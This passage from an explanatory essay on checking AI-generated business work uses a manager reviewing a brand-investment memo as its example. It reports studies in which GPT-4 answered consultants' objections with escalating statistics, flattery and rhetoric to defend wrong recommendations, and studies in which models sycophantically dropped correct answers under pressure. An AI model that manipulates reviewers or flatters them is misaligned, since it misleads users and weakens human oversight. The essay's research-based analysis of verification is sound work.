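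Developers are also building checks into the tools. *SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet system with a separate component that checks each answer and reruns the work if necessary. The system as a whole did better on tests of spreadsheet reasoning, but it can only check an answer against its own interpretation of the question. If the user meant distinct products and the system counted units, every rerun could repeat the mistake.

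It still helps when a person spots a fault, because models correct more faults when a user points them out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash corrected about 91% of faults with this feedback, compared with 82% without it.

### Highlighting possible errors

Software can also mark the passages that deserve attention and leave the judgement to the reader. The consulting firm Accenture and researchers from MIT tested this in a field experiment with 140 Accenture research professionals. Each participant had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT.

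Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, explains that orange marked text that might be untrue, and purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases and public information. Information that was in the prompt but missing from the output appeared in blue below the output. The blue text automates the comparison between output and instructions, so, like a manual comparison, it cannot flag something that the user never mentioned.

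The researchers divided participants at random into three groups. *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, a newsletter article about the experiment, gives the share of omissions that each group found:

| Group | What the highlighting showed | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | Nothing | 17% |
| Medium friction | Possible errors and omissions | 54% |
| Full friction | Possible errors, omissions and text likely to be correct | 48% |

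Highlighting roughly tripled the share of omissions that people found, but even the best group missed nearly half of them. Highlighting helped less with errors. According to the same article, people without it missed 10% to 31% more errors than those with it, depending on the comparison group. These are relative figures, so they don't show what share of the errors anyone caught.

Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that full highlighting made the task take longer and that medium highlighting seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that accuracy improved without a significant increase in time. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture developed the highlighting tool, so independent replication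 would be valuable.

Highlighting could also make people less careful with unmarked text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a document has ten errors and a reader finds five of them without help. With highlighting, the reader finds 90% of the marked errors but only 25% of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks eight errors, the reader finds 7.7 on average. If it marks only three, the reader finds about 4.5, which is worse than having no tool. A company that wants to use highlighting should therefore find out how many errors the tool misses in the company's own documents.

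Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. Chakraborty and Stackpole present this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. They may be right, but the answers don't prove it, because people can benefit from a highlighted passage without learning anything general about errors. A test for overconfidence would compare the number of errors people thought they had caught with the number they had actually caught.

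Employers can make that comparison by planting errors. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) suggests introducing random errors to test employees and rewarding those who are vigilant. This is a known-answer check on the reviewer instead of the spreadsheet. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones, since someone who catches every misspelt name may still miss a plausible but wrong percentage. Before the document goes out, the employer also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

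Other cues have had mixed results. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who used an AI search tool became significantly more accurate when colours showed how confident the model was in its answers. Such colours can help only where the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Newer tools often also display the model's reasoning. Perera and colleagues found that this helped 10 of their 12 participants feel confident in the output, but participants still missed about half of the visual errors.

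### When consistent output is false

Exposing errors can work where fact-checking is impossible. The manager corrected the growth rate without finding an industry report, and could test a spreadsheet of confidential sales figures that no outside source contains. But the checker needs some skill in the method. Several participants in the study by Gu and colleagues were less confident in their checks because they did not fully understand the code. Knowing the programming language mattered less than knowing what the analysis had to do. One participant who had never used Python followed the steps by translating them into SQL, a language for querying databases.

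Consistency is also weak evidence of truth, because recalculating does not check the inputs. Tracing the sales figures back to the accounts would expose invented figures, but not a mistake in the accounts. So even when the arithmetic is correct, the manager still has to fact-check the inputs that matter to the decision.

A tool can process real data consistently and still produce a wrong answer. In one task, Gu and colleagues asked for the five best-selling television frequencies in a dataset with untidy entries. Code Interpreter cleaned up the frequency column and counted the remaining entries, but it overlooked correct values in other columns. Recounting the cleaned column would have given the same wrong answer.

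## Challenging a conclusion and what the model does in reply

The advice in a memo can be bad even if every number is correct. After the manager has corrected Brand A's growth to 30% and confirmed the sales figures, it is still unclear whether growth was the right thing to measure. Recalculation can't settle that question, so the manager has to challenge the reasoning.

### What a good challenge contains

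A good challenge states the assumption in dispute, a rival conclusion, and the evidence that would decide between the two conclusions. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without giving any of these, so if the model changes its answer, the user can't tell whether the new answer is better.

The memo assumes that the fastest-growing brand will give the best return on new investment. Suppose Brand C's sales rose from $50 million to $60 million, which is only 20% growth. The rival conclusion is that the company should invest in Brand C because it keeps more of each dollar it takes in. The deciding evidence is each brand's profit margin, which is the share of sales left after costs:

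extra profit = extra sales × profit margin.

If Brand C's margin is 15%, its extra $10 million in sales brought in $1.5 million of profit. Brand A added $12 million in sales, so it needs a margin of 1.5 ÷ 12, or 12.5%, to match that profit. It is better to work out this threshold before looking up Brand A's margin, because a standard is harder to change once it is written down. If the accounts show a margin of 4%, Brand A's growth was worth only $480,000 in profit, and the case for Brand C is much stronger.

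The challenge could also fail, because the calculation assumes that investment would bring each brand about as many new sales as last year, at the same margin. Someone defending the memo might reply that Brand A is young and its costs will fall as it grows. That is a reasonable answer, and the manager can test it by checking whether Brand A's margin has risen along with its sales. Without such a test, the more convincing writer tends to win the argument, which puts the manager at a disadvantage against a language model.

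### What GPT-4 did when consultants objected

Randazzo and colleagues studied such arguments in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, their paper on the consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They had financial data and interview notes. The researchers deliberately chose a problem beyond what GPT-4 could reliably do.

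The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all. They identified the points at which a consultant was trying to validate the output, and then classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. They found 14 tactics and grouped them under the three appeals of classical rhetoric. The examples below come from Walsh:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did in its replies |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but described them as minor, displayed its calculations, or told the user that they had not supplied the data |
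| Logic (logos) | Compared brands with precise-looking figures and reframed its analysis to support the same recommendation |
| Emotion (pathos) | Agreed with the user's assessment, copied their wording, and wrote "we" as though the two were partners |

When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the recommendation. After more questions, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. Randazzo and colleagues call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

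Suppose the manager checking the Brand A memo points out that growth is 30%, not 35%. The model might apologise, correct the figure, praise the manager's eye for detail and add that Brand A is still the clear choice. If the manager then asks about profit, the model might produce a table that scores five brands on market trends, customer loyalty and supply chains, with Brand A on top. The manager would then have a longer document to check and still not know the profit margin.

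Ferrazzi and Smith report that the model's attempts at persuasion grew with all three forms of scrutiny, and Walsh describes how replies changed with persistence, but neither compares the forms to show which provokes the most persuasion. So there is no good reason to think that correcting a percentage is safer or riskier than disputing the recommendation.

### What the study's numbers count

Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) and Skills4Good AI report 244 consultants, whereas Walsh reports 72, as do Ferrazzi and Smith. Skills4Good AI also mentions 132 validation attempts.

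The figures are consistent if 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output a total of 132 times. Walsh's description of the 72 as consultants who attempted validation supports this reading. The 4,339 prompts probably come from all 244 consultants, or about 18 each. If they came only from the 72, each would have written about 60 on a single business case. This breakdown is inferred from separate accounts and could be wrong.

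If the inference is right, about seven in ten consultants never questioned GPT-4's output in the chat. Some may have checked it elsewhere, which would not appear in the logs. Persuasion bombing can only affect people who object to the output, so most of these consultants were apparently not exposed to it.

### Whether the replies changed anyone's decision

The published accounts of the study describe what GPT-4 wrote, but none reports a measured effect on the consultants' final recommendations. Randazzo told Walsh that the user is persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. That may well happen, as it does with doctors who accept wrong advice, but counting persuasive tactics can't show how often, because a consultant could ignore the flattery and recommend another brand.

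A larger experiment, described in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023), did measure decisions. Researchers from Harvard, MIT, Wharton and elsewhere gave 758 BCG consultants realistic tasks, one of which fell outside GPT-4's capabilities. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The 244 consultants in the persuasion study probably came from this experiment. It divided participants between two kinds of task and gave about two thirds of them GPT-4, so roughly 250 would have worked on the business case with the model.

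The 19-point gap shows that using GPT-4 led consultants to more wrong answers, but it doesn't show that persuasion bombing was the reason. Consultants who accepted the first answer without argument would have produced the same gap. To separate these explanations, the researchers could take consultants who started with the same wrong answer and check whether those who objected in the chat abandoned it more often than those who didn't. If they did, challenging the model would be worthwhile despite its rhetoric.

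### Objections to the study

The evidence comes from one firm, one task and one model, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also lacks a comparison with conversations in which consultants didn't try to validate the output. Replies might become longer and more insistent in any long conversation, or after any follow-up question. Consultants who asked neutral questions, such as "what else should I know about these brands?", would have made a good comparison group.

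The definition of validation adds to this problem because, according to Walsh, many of the logged exchanges were requests for further clarification or justification. A model that supplies a justification when asked has followed the instruction. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly writes that language models emulate how people respond when told to validate an answer.

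Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and he remarks that as a business student he might defend his own approach against a professor's judgement. His doubt is probably misplaced. In the larger experiment, graders marked each recommendation against a fixed answer, and more than four in five of the consultants working without AI reached it. That doesn't prove the answer right, but so many consultants would be unlikely to agree independently on an arbitrary choice.

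His remark about defending an answer is harder to dismiss. If the manager objects that Brand A's sales fell when they actually rose, the model should stand by its answer. Defending an answer is a fault only when the answer is wrong or the model supports it with something other than evidence. The classification of tactics doesn't always separate justified defence from faulty defence. Walsh gives "it seems you did not provide any financial data" as an example of deflecting responsibility, but if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the data, that reply was accurate and useful. Similarly, an apology followed by a correction could be rhetoric or ordinary good manners.

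Skills4Good AI's claim that objections led to escalation in all 132 attempts deserves some caution. The result may mean that GPT-4 never reconsidered, or that the researchers could find at least one of 14 tactics in almost any polite and detailed reply.

### The case for taking it seriously

The researchers still have a good case because they observed professionals working on a realistic problem and recorded what the model wrote, rather than relying on people's memories. GPT-4 tended to get the task wrong, so much of what it defended was probably mistaken. MIT Sloan (2025) quotes Katherine Kellogg, one of the researchers, from a Charter Works article as saying that when consultants tried to push back, "the AI didn't concede". Many companies rely on a human reviewer to catch errors, and that safeguard is weaker if the model responds to the reviewer's objections with more arguments for the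 error.

Evidence from newer models supports one part of their account. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes GPT-4 flooding consultants with data and analysis they hadn't requested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that information is the main source of a model's persuasive advantage. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts had chosen and researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000.

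The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but the AI still won. Coached experts could match it once the researchers restricted it to human reply speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from presenting more information faster.

This suggests that users who want to argue inside the chat can limit the model's reply as a precaution. The manager can ask for the single strongest reason to prefer Brand A, in two sentences, with the figure it depends on, and then has one claim to check instead of twenty. Nobody seems to have tested whether the limit helps reviewers catch errors, and the experiments were about persuading people on topics such as policy and charity. Walsh reports that the researchers advise requesting neutral and academic replies, which could help for similar reasons.

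It is also uncertain how far persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models are now more persuasive than expert humans in studies, but argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them. Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to read the arguments, a manager can close the window and check the accounts.

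The study gives a good reason not to conduct the whole review inside the chat, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, who told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A person who checks the output against the accounts is also a human in the loop, and is using evidence that GPT-4's rhetoric doesn't affect.

### When models give way instead

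In other tests, models have done nearly the opposite and abandoned correct answers when a user objected. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues asked ten models to classify text and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%. These models date from the same period as the GPT-4 that the consultants used, so their age doesn't explain the difference.

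In August 2025, Tan, Chin and colleagues introduced DuET-PD, a test that measures both faults, giving up a right answer and rejecting a correction. After the model answers a multiple-choice question, the tester argues over several turns for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. Under sustained misleading persuasion, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of only 27.32% on a set of difficult academic questions. Among the open-source models tested, newer ones tended to be more sycophantic than older ones.

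Tan and colleagues trained a small Llama model on some examples in which it should hold firm and others in which it should yield, because training it to resist every objection would make it reject valid corrections too. Its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it also became more receptive to valid corrections. Making a model harder to mislead therefore doesn't have to make it less open to correction, although a user has no way of knowing how well a particular model's training has balanced the two.

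*SycEval*, published by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues in February 2025, tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions. After a rebuttal, the models moved towards the user's position in 58.19% of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%.

Those figures make giving way look beneficial on balance, but they depend on how the researchers designed the objections. The researchers argued for the right answer whenever the model was wrong, and for a wrong answer whenever it was right. Real users don't know in advance whether the model is right, and a user who often objects to correct answers would do much more harm than these totals suggest. Among the types of objection, simple ones produced the most corrections, while those that cited an invented source were the most likely to make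 a model abandon a correct answer.

Later models seem less likely to agree, though the figures vary greatly with the test. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Two months later, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev gave models false mathematical statements and asked for proofs. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested but still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, corrected about 91% of faults when users pointed them out. This shows that it can accept valid criticism, but not whether it would resist mistaken criticism.

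### Why the model's reply is weak evidence

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the sycophancy tests, the user usually proposes a specific alternative to a short answer, and the model can give way by choosing another option. The consultants were often asking for the reasons behind a long recommendation, which prompts the model to supply more of them. The researchers may also have classified the same words differently. "You are correct in your assessment" counts as evidence of sycophancy in the sycophancy tests and as an emotional appeal in the research on consultants. A single reply can be both if it agrees with the criticism but keeps the recommendation.

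The manager needs a reply that depends on who is right. If a model concedes to every objection or defends every answer, its reply is no evidence of whether the objection was correct. A concession is useful evidence only if the model concedes much more often to correct objections than to mistaken ones.

Suppose the manager's objections are right half the time, and the model concedes to 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the mistaken ones. When it concedes, the chance that the manager was right is

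(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

So hearing "you're right" should raise the manager's confidence only from 50% to 57%. If the model holds firm, the manager's chance of being right falls to about 33%, a bigger change but still far from decisive. If the model conceded to 90% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones, a concession would raise the chance to 90%. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the subject, the model and the wording of the objection.

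The wording of a challenge matters partly because models respond to signs of what the user wants. Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* (September 2025) that models were more easily swayed when a user's objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback also swayed them more easily than a formal critique did.

An objection that states an assumption, a rival conclusion and evidence is better for human readers, but in the chat it may also make the model more likely to agree, whether or not the objection is right. It is safer to ask for the evidence without revealing the preferred conclusion. The manager could write "List the profit margin of every brand, with the row of the accounts it comes from", which gives the model little to agree or disagree with, and then compare the margins with the 12.5% threshold.

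### Starting a fresh session

A new conversation removes the earlier exchange, including the model's original answer. It also lets the user put the question better, by presenting both arguments side by side and asking the model to evaluate them. Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up in a conversation than when the two arguments were presented this way.

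The manager can therefore write short cases for Brand A and Brand C, similar in length and tone, and ask which is better supported by the attached accounts. The request shouldn't reveal who wrote either case. Repeating the comparison in another new session with the order reversed also helps, because a preference that changes with the order is not a judgement about the brands.

A fresh session doesn't remove the model's general tendencies. A model that tends to treat growth as the main sign of a good investment will probably do so again. Repeating the question in a fresh session is most useful for checking whether the first answer depended on the earlier conversation.

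### Asking a colleague

A colleague who knows the clothing business brings information the model may never have had, such as a supplier's plan to raise its prices. The colleague can also take responsibility for a judgement, which matters when the company has to choose between fast growth and steady profit. Consulting a colleague takes time, however.

How the manager presents the memo may affect how carefully the colleague reads it. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) reports an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and three collaborators at BCG, involving dozens of companies that treat AI systems as "employees". Managers who were told that an AI employee had produced a document reviewed it less carefully, and missed errors that others caught when they believed a human had produced it.

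Wiles suspects that managers did not see an AI employee's mistakes as their responsibility, since they could blame the technical team or the executives who had introduced it. If she is right, it makes more sense to tell the colleague that their name will be on the recommendation than to hide the memo's origin, because reviewers should know that an AI system wrote it. The manager should also ask for the colleague's view before sharing the model's, and ask whether the colleague used a model to form it.

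### Using a second model as critic

Randazzo and colleagues recommend "judge agents". Walsh explains that companies would run these agents continuously alongside the system that does the work, instead of depending on occasional questions from a person. Judge agents are cheap to run and don't get tired.

Asking a second model may not expose an error, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently and at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

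Agreement between models is much less reassuring when they share errors. Suppose two models each recommend the right brand 80% of the time, and there are only two brands to choose from. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. Now suppose a shared bias towards growth makes both wrong in 14% of cases, while each is still right 80% of the time. When they agree, they are then right about 84% of the time, only four percentage points more often than one model alone.

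Models may also favour AI-written text. According to Infobae, a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that several language models disfavoured text written by people. A later paper found that models used to screen job applicants favoured CVs written with AI help over those written entirely by humans. A judge agent that compares the model's memo with a colleague's objection may therefore favour the memo because of its style.

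Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If a second model recommends Brand C, at least one model must be wrong, and the manager can look for the assumption on which they differ. A critic can also list considerations the manager hadn't thought of, such as debt or the cost of new shops, and the manager can check each one without trusting the critic's verdict.

### Having two models argue opposite sides

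Another option is to have AI systems disagree on purpose. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (June 2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream beliefs and people with sceptical beliefs judged whether the claims were true. In the debate condition, two AI systems argued opposite sides with evidence. In the "consultancy" condition, which is closer to an ordinary chat, each judge talked to a single AI adviser.

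Judges were 10% more accurate overall with debate. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics, and debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy. An opposing model's instructions encourage it to point out what the first model left out. This makes debate a plausible remedy for persuasion bombing, where all the extra information supports one answer.

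The human judges were still right only about 70% of the time. The claims also had answers that researchers could establish, which may not be true of a question such as whether to prefer growth or profit. If both models miss the same problem, neither will raise it. Debate can also make a weak position look respectable, since the model assigned to defend it will always produce some argument.

For the memo, the manager could ask one session for the best case for Brand A and another for the best case for Brand C, each in at most ten lines and using only figures from the accounts. The manager could then ask each session which fact would most damage its case, and check those facts, because the better-written case may still use the wrong numbers.

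### Written provocations beside the output

Software can also raise objections before the user thinks of any. In January 2025, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues published a study of "provocations", brief texts that criticise an AI system's output and suggest alternatives. One beside the Brand A memo might read: "This ranking uses growth alone. A slower-growing brand with a higher margin could earn more." The user sees the objection without having to argue with the model.

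The researchers gave 24 people shortlisting tasks, some with provocations and some without. They found that provocations could prompt participants to think critically about the output and their own reasoning. The effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much participants knew, whether they felt responsible for the result, and whether they could act on the provocation. For example, the manager can act on "compare profit margins" by checking the accounts, but "consider other factors" is too vague to act on.

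The study is small and looked at how people thought, not whether they chose better shortlists. A provocation written by a model can be wrong or trivial, and users who see one beside every paragraph may learn to ignore them. But a manager can get some of the benefit without special software by writing down, before opening the memo, what a good recommendation should consider. That list would probably include profit, and the manager would then easily notice that the memo leaves it out.

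## How much checking is worth its cost

The manager doesn't have time to do every possible check. Opening the industry report, testing the spreadsheet and asking a colleague about margins all take time that the AI draft was supposed to save. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely it is to find an error and how much harm that error would do.

### Comparing the three forms

In this table, "measured" entries rest on results from the studies described earlier, and "reasoned" entries follow only from how the method works.

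| | Time | Skill needed | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | About five minutes per claim (measured) | Finding and judging sources (measured) | Invented sources, false quotations, outdated figures (measured) | Omissions and bad inferences (reasoned) |
| Exposing errors | Seconds for a sum, much longer for tracing data (reasoned) | Arithmetic, or knowing what the analysis has to do (reasoned) | 17% of omissions without highlighting, about half with it (measured) | False inputs that agree with each other (reasoned) |
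| Challenging | Minutes to days, depending on the evidence needed (reasoned) | Knowledge of the subject (reasoned) | Wrong criteria and gaps the instructions never mentioned (reasoned) | False facts that both sides accept (reasoned) |

The five-minute figure is a rough average from the two postgraduate students who checked claims against academic papers. Other material could take much more or less time. The entire row for challenging is based on reasoning, because the study of consultants recorded GPT-4's replies but not how many errors the consultants caught. Nobody seems to have timed all three forms of verification on the same document, so it is unclear which finds the most errors per hour.

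It often works well to start with the quickest check, but it can make sense to challenge the memo's reasoning first. If growth is the wrong basis for the decision, the manager doesn't need to spend an afternoon confirming every brand's growth rate.

### A rule for deciding what to check

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

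Here p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and L is the loss avoided by finding it. The cost of the check is c, f is the chance that it rejects a correct claim, and A is the cost of that false alarm.

Suppose the memo's market figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would find 80% of such errors, and an error would cost the company $2,000. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80. It takes five minutes of the manager's time, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of correct figures and each false alarm costs $100, that adds $1.90, for a total of $6.90. The manager should therefore make the check. It would not be worth making if an error would cost less than about $170, as might be the case for the year the company founded Brand A.

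Recalculating the growth rate takes perhaps 20 seconds, or 33 cents of the manager's time. If this check finds nearly every wrong percentage, it is worth doing even when an error would cost only $7. When time is short, the manager can divide the expected benefit of each check by the minutes it takes and start with the check that has the highest result.

The rule depends on accurate inputs, and p is particularly hard to know. The hallucination rates described earlier ranged from about 1% on well-documented topics to about 30% on difficult questions, even with web search. The same five-minute check is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $870 at the 1% rate, or $27 at the 30% rate. Software that highlights doubtful passages can help users focus on claims with a higher p.

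L also depends on when the user finds the error. Finding the error in the market figure before the company opens new shops could save the full $2,000, but finding it a year later may save nothing.

### How many errors remain

Suppose the full memo contains 40 independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that it contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the manager checks every claim and catches 80% of the errors, each claim still has a 1% chance of being wrong. About one memo in three would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). To bring that below 5%, the manager would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

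A second check that also catches 80% would reduce the figure from 33% to about 8%, but only if it tends to miss different errors from the first. Repeating the same check would probably help much less.

Real errors aren't independent either. If the model misread one table, it may have got ten figures wrong at once. For the same average number of errors, this clustering makes an error-free memo more likely, but a memo with errors will tend to have more of them. Clustering also gives the manager a reason to check the figures near any that turn out to be wrong.

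### When the draft stops saving time

Suppose the manager could write the memo alone in four hours, while requesting and reading the AI draft takes 20 minutes. Each check takes five minutes, and correcting an error takes 15. Twelve of the draft's 40 claims matter to the decision.

| Claims checked | Total time | Time saved | Errors left, on average | Errors left that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
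| None | 20 minutes | 220 minutes | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The 12 that matter | 87 minutes | 153 minutes | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| All 40 | 244 minutes | −4 minutes | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Checking every claim in the draft takes slightly longer than writing the memo from scratch. The draft stops saving time once checking takes more than about 4.9 minutes per claim. Checking only the claims that matter keeps most of the time saved and leaves as few important errors as checking every claim.

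This assumes that the manager can recognise the 12 important claims, which takes some knowledge of the decision. It also leaves out the mistakes the manager would make when writing alone. But someone who has copied every figure from the accounts already knows where each one came from, which the reader of an AI draft has to find out.

### How GDPval counts review and failed work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a similar calculation with measured times. They tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Experts in the same occupation then compared work by models and people without being told which was which.

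On the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers then assumed that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time.

The win rate, w, is how often graders rated the model's work better than the human's. For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. In a second version, the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. That takes 1/w attempts on average, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5. The table shows how many times faster than an unaided professional each approach would be:

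| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review | Review, then redo if needed | Review and retry until good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produces its output 90 times as fast as a professional, but the speed advantage shrinks to 12% once someone has reviewed the work and redone the failures. GPT-4o makes the professional slower, because a reviewer spends nearly two hours on each attempt and rejects seven out of eight. A model saves time only if reviewers accept more than about 27% of its attempts, which is the review time divided by the time a professional needs to do the task.

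Some of the assumptions are unfavorable to the models. A draft that only equals the human's work counts as a failure, and the professional is assumed to redo every failure from scratch. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". A manager would probably edit such a draft instead of discarding it. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that professionals would get faster at reviewing and improve their prompts between attempts, and that the analysis leaves out the time people spend reviewing human work.

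Other assumptions are generous about how well and how quickly people can check. The formula treats every review as correct, although two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The graders could also compare the model's work with another piece of work, which an ordinary user can't do. And judging which of two reports is better may take less time than checking every figure in one of them.

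The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. With one attempt, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If 1% of its outputs contained a catastrophic mistake and reviewers missed a fifth of those, the saving would disappear if each missed mistake cost $27,000 on average, which is easy to imagine in law or medicine. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

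### What newer models change

Newer models do much better on the same test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and produced its work at more than 11 times the speed and less than 1% of the cost of professionals. The speed and cost figures exclude any review of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives wins or ties of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, gives no GDPval score.

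These scores count ties, so they aren't comparable with the win rates in the table. If a professional accepts ties as well as wins and review still takes 109 minutes, a score of 84.9% reduces the expected time to about 170 minutes, plus the model's running time. That is up to 2.4 times as fast as working alone, and review makes up nearly two thirds of the total. Even a model that never failed could make the professional only 3.7 times as fast, because review would still take 109 minutes.

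Estimated time savings therefore depend heavily on the assumed review time. According to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results*, Ethan Mollick extrapolated from the benchmark that GPT-5.4 could save 4 hours and 38 minutes on a seven-hour task, after retries and one hour of review. Assuming GDPval's 109 minutes of review instead would reduce that saving by at least 49 minutes. The article briefly summarizes a social media post, so his estimate is only rough.

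### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this imbalance to spread through the economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to see whether something worked. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification becomes the scarce input that limits growth.

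They use the same idea to explain which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds, so checking took little effort compared with the value of the output. Longer and riskier tasks don't have that advantage, which can leave AI-written code waiting in a queue for human review.

Catalini and colleagues think that when verification is scarce, many companies will use unverified output anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the damage. The researchers also expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink. Companies automate the routine tasks that junior staff learn to judge work by doing, and senior staff also turn their expertise into training data for the systems that may replace them.

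The best objection is that verification can take less effort too. Testing a spreadsheet formula once against a known answer checks it for all twenty brands. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, only five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Prompting GPT-5 to inspect its own files raised its win rate by five points, so it removed some faults before anyone had to review them.

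Better models also need less checking under the decision rule. If a model produces ten times as many claims but makes errors a tenth as often, the total number of errors stays the same.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The earlier finding that models often agree on the same wrong answer supports this. The automated grader's 66% agreement with experts' preferences doesn't refute it, because matching preferences is different from finding a false figure.

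Checking whether a model is reliable also takes work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its claims are wrong, a company would have to check about 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims and 250 hours. A large company can spread these hours over thousands of memos, but it may have to repeat the checks when the model or the subject changes.

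The argument rests on a theoretical model, so it can't establish how quickly either cost will fall. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in monitoring tools and training so that verification keeps up, which would make little sense if the cost of verification couldn't fall. Their claim looks strongest for work where nobody learns the right answer for years, such as a long-term investment, and weakest where a program can test the result immediately.

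### What people say about their checking

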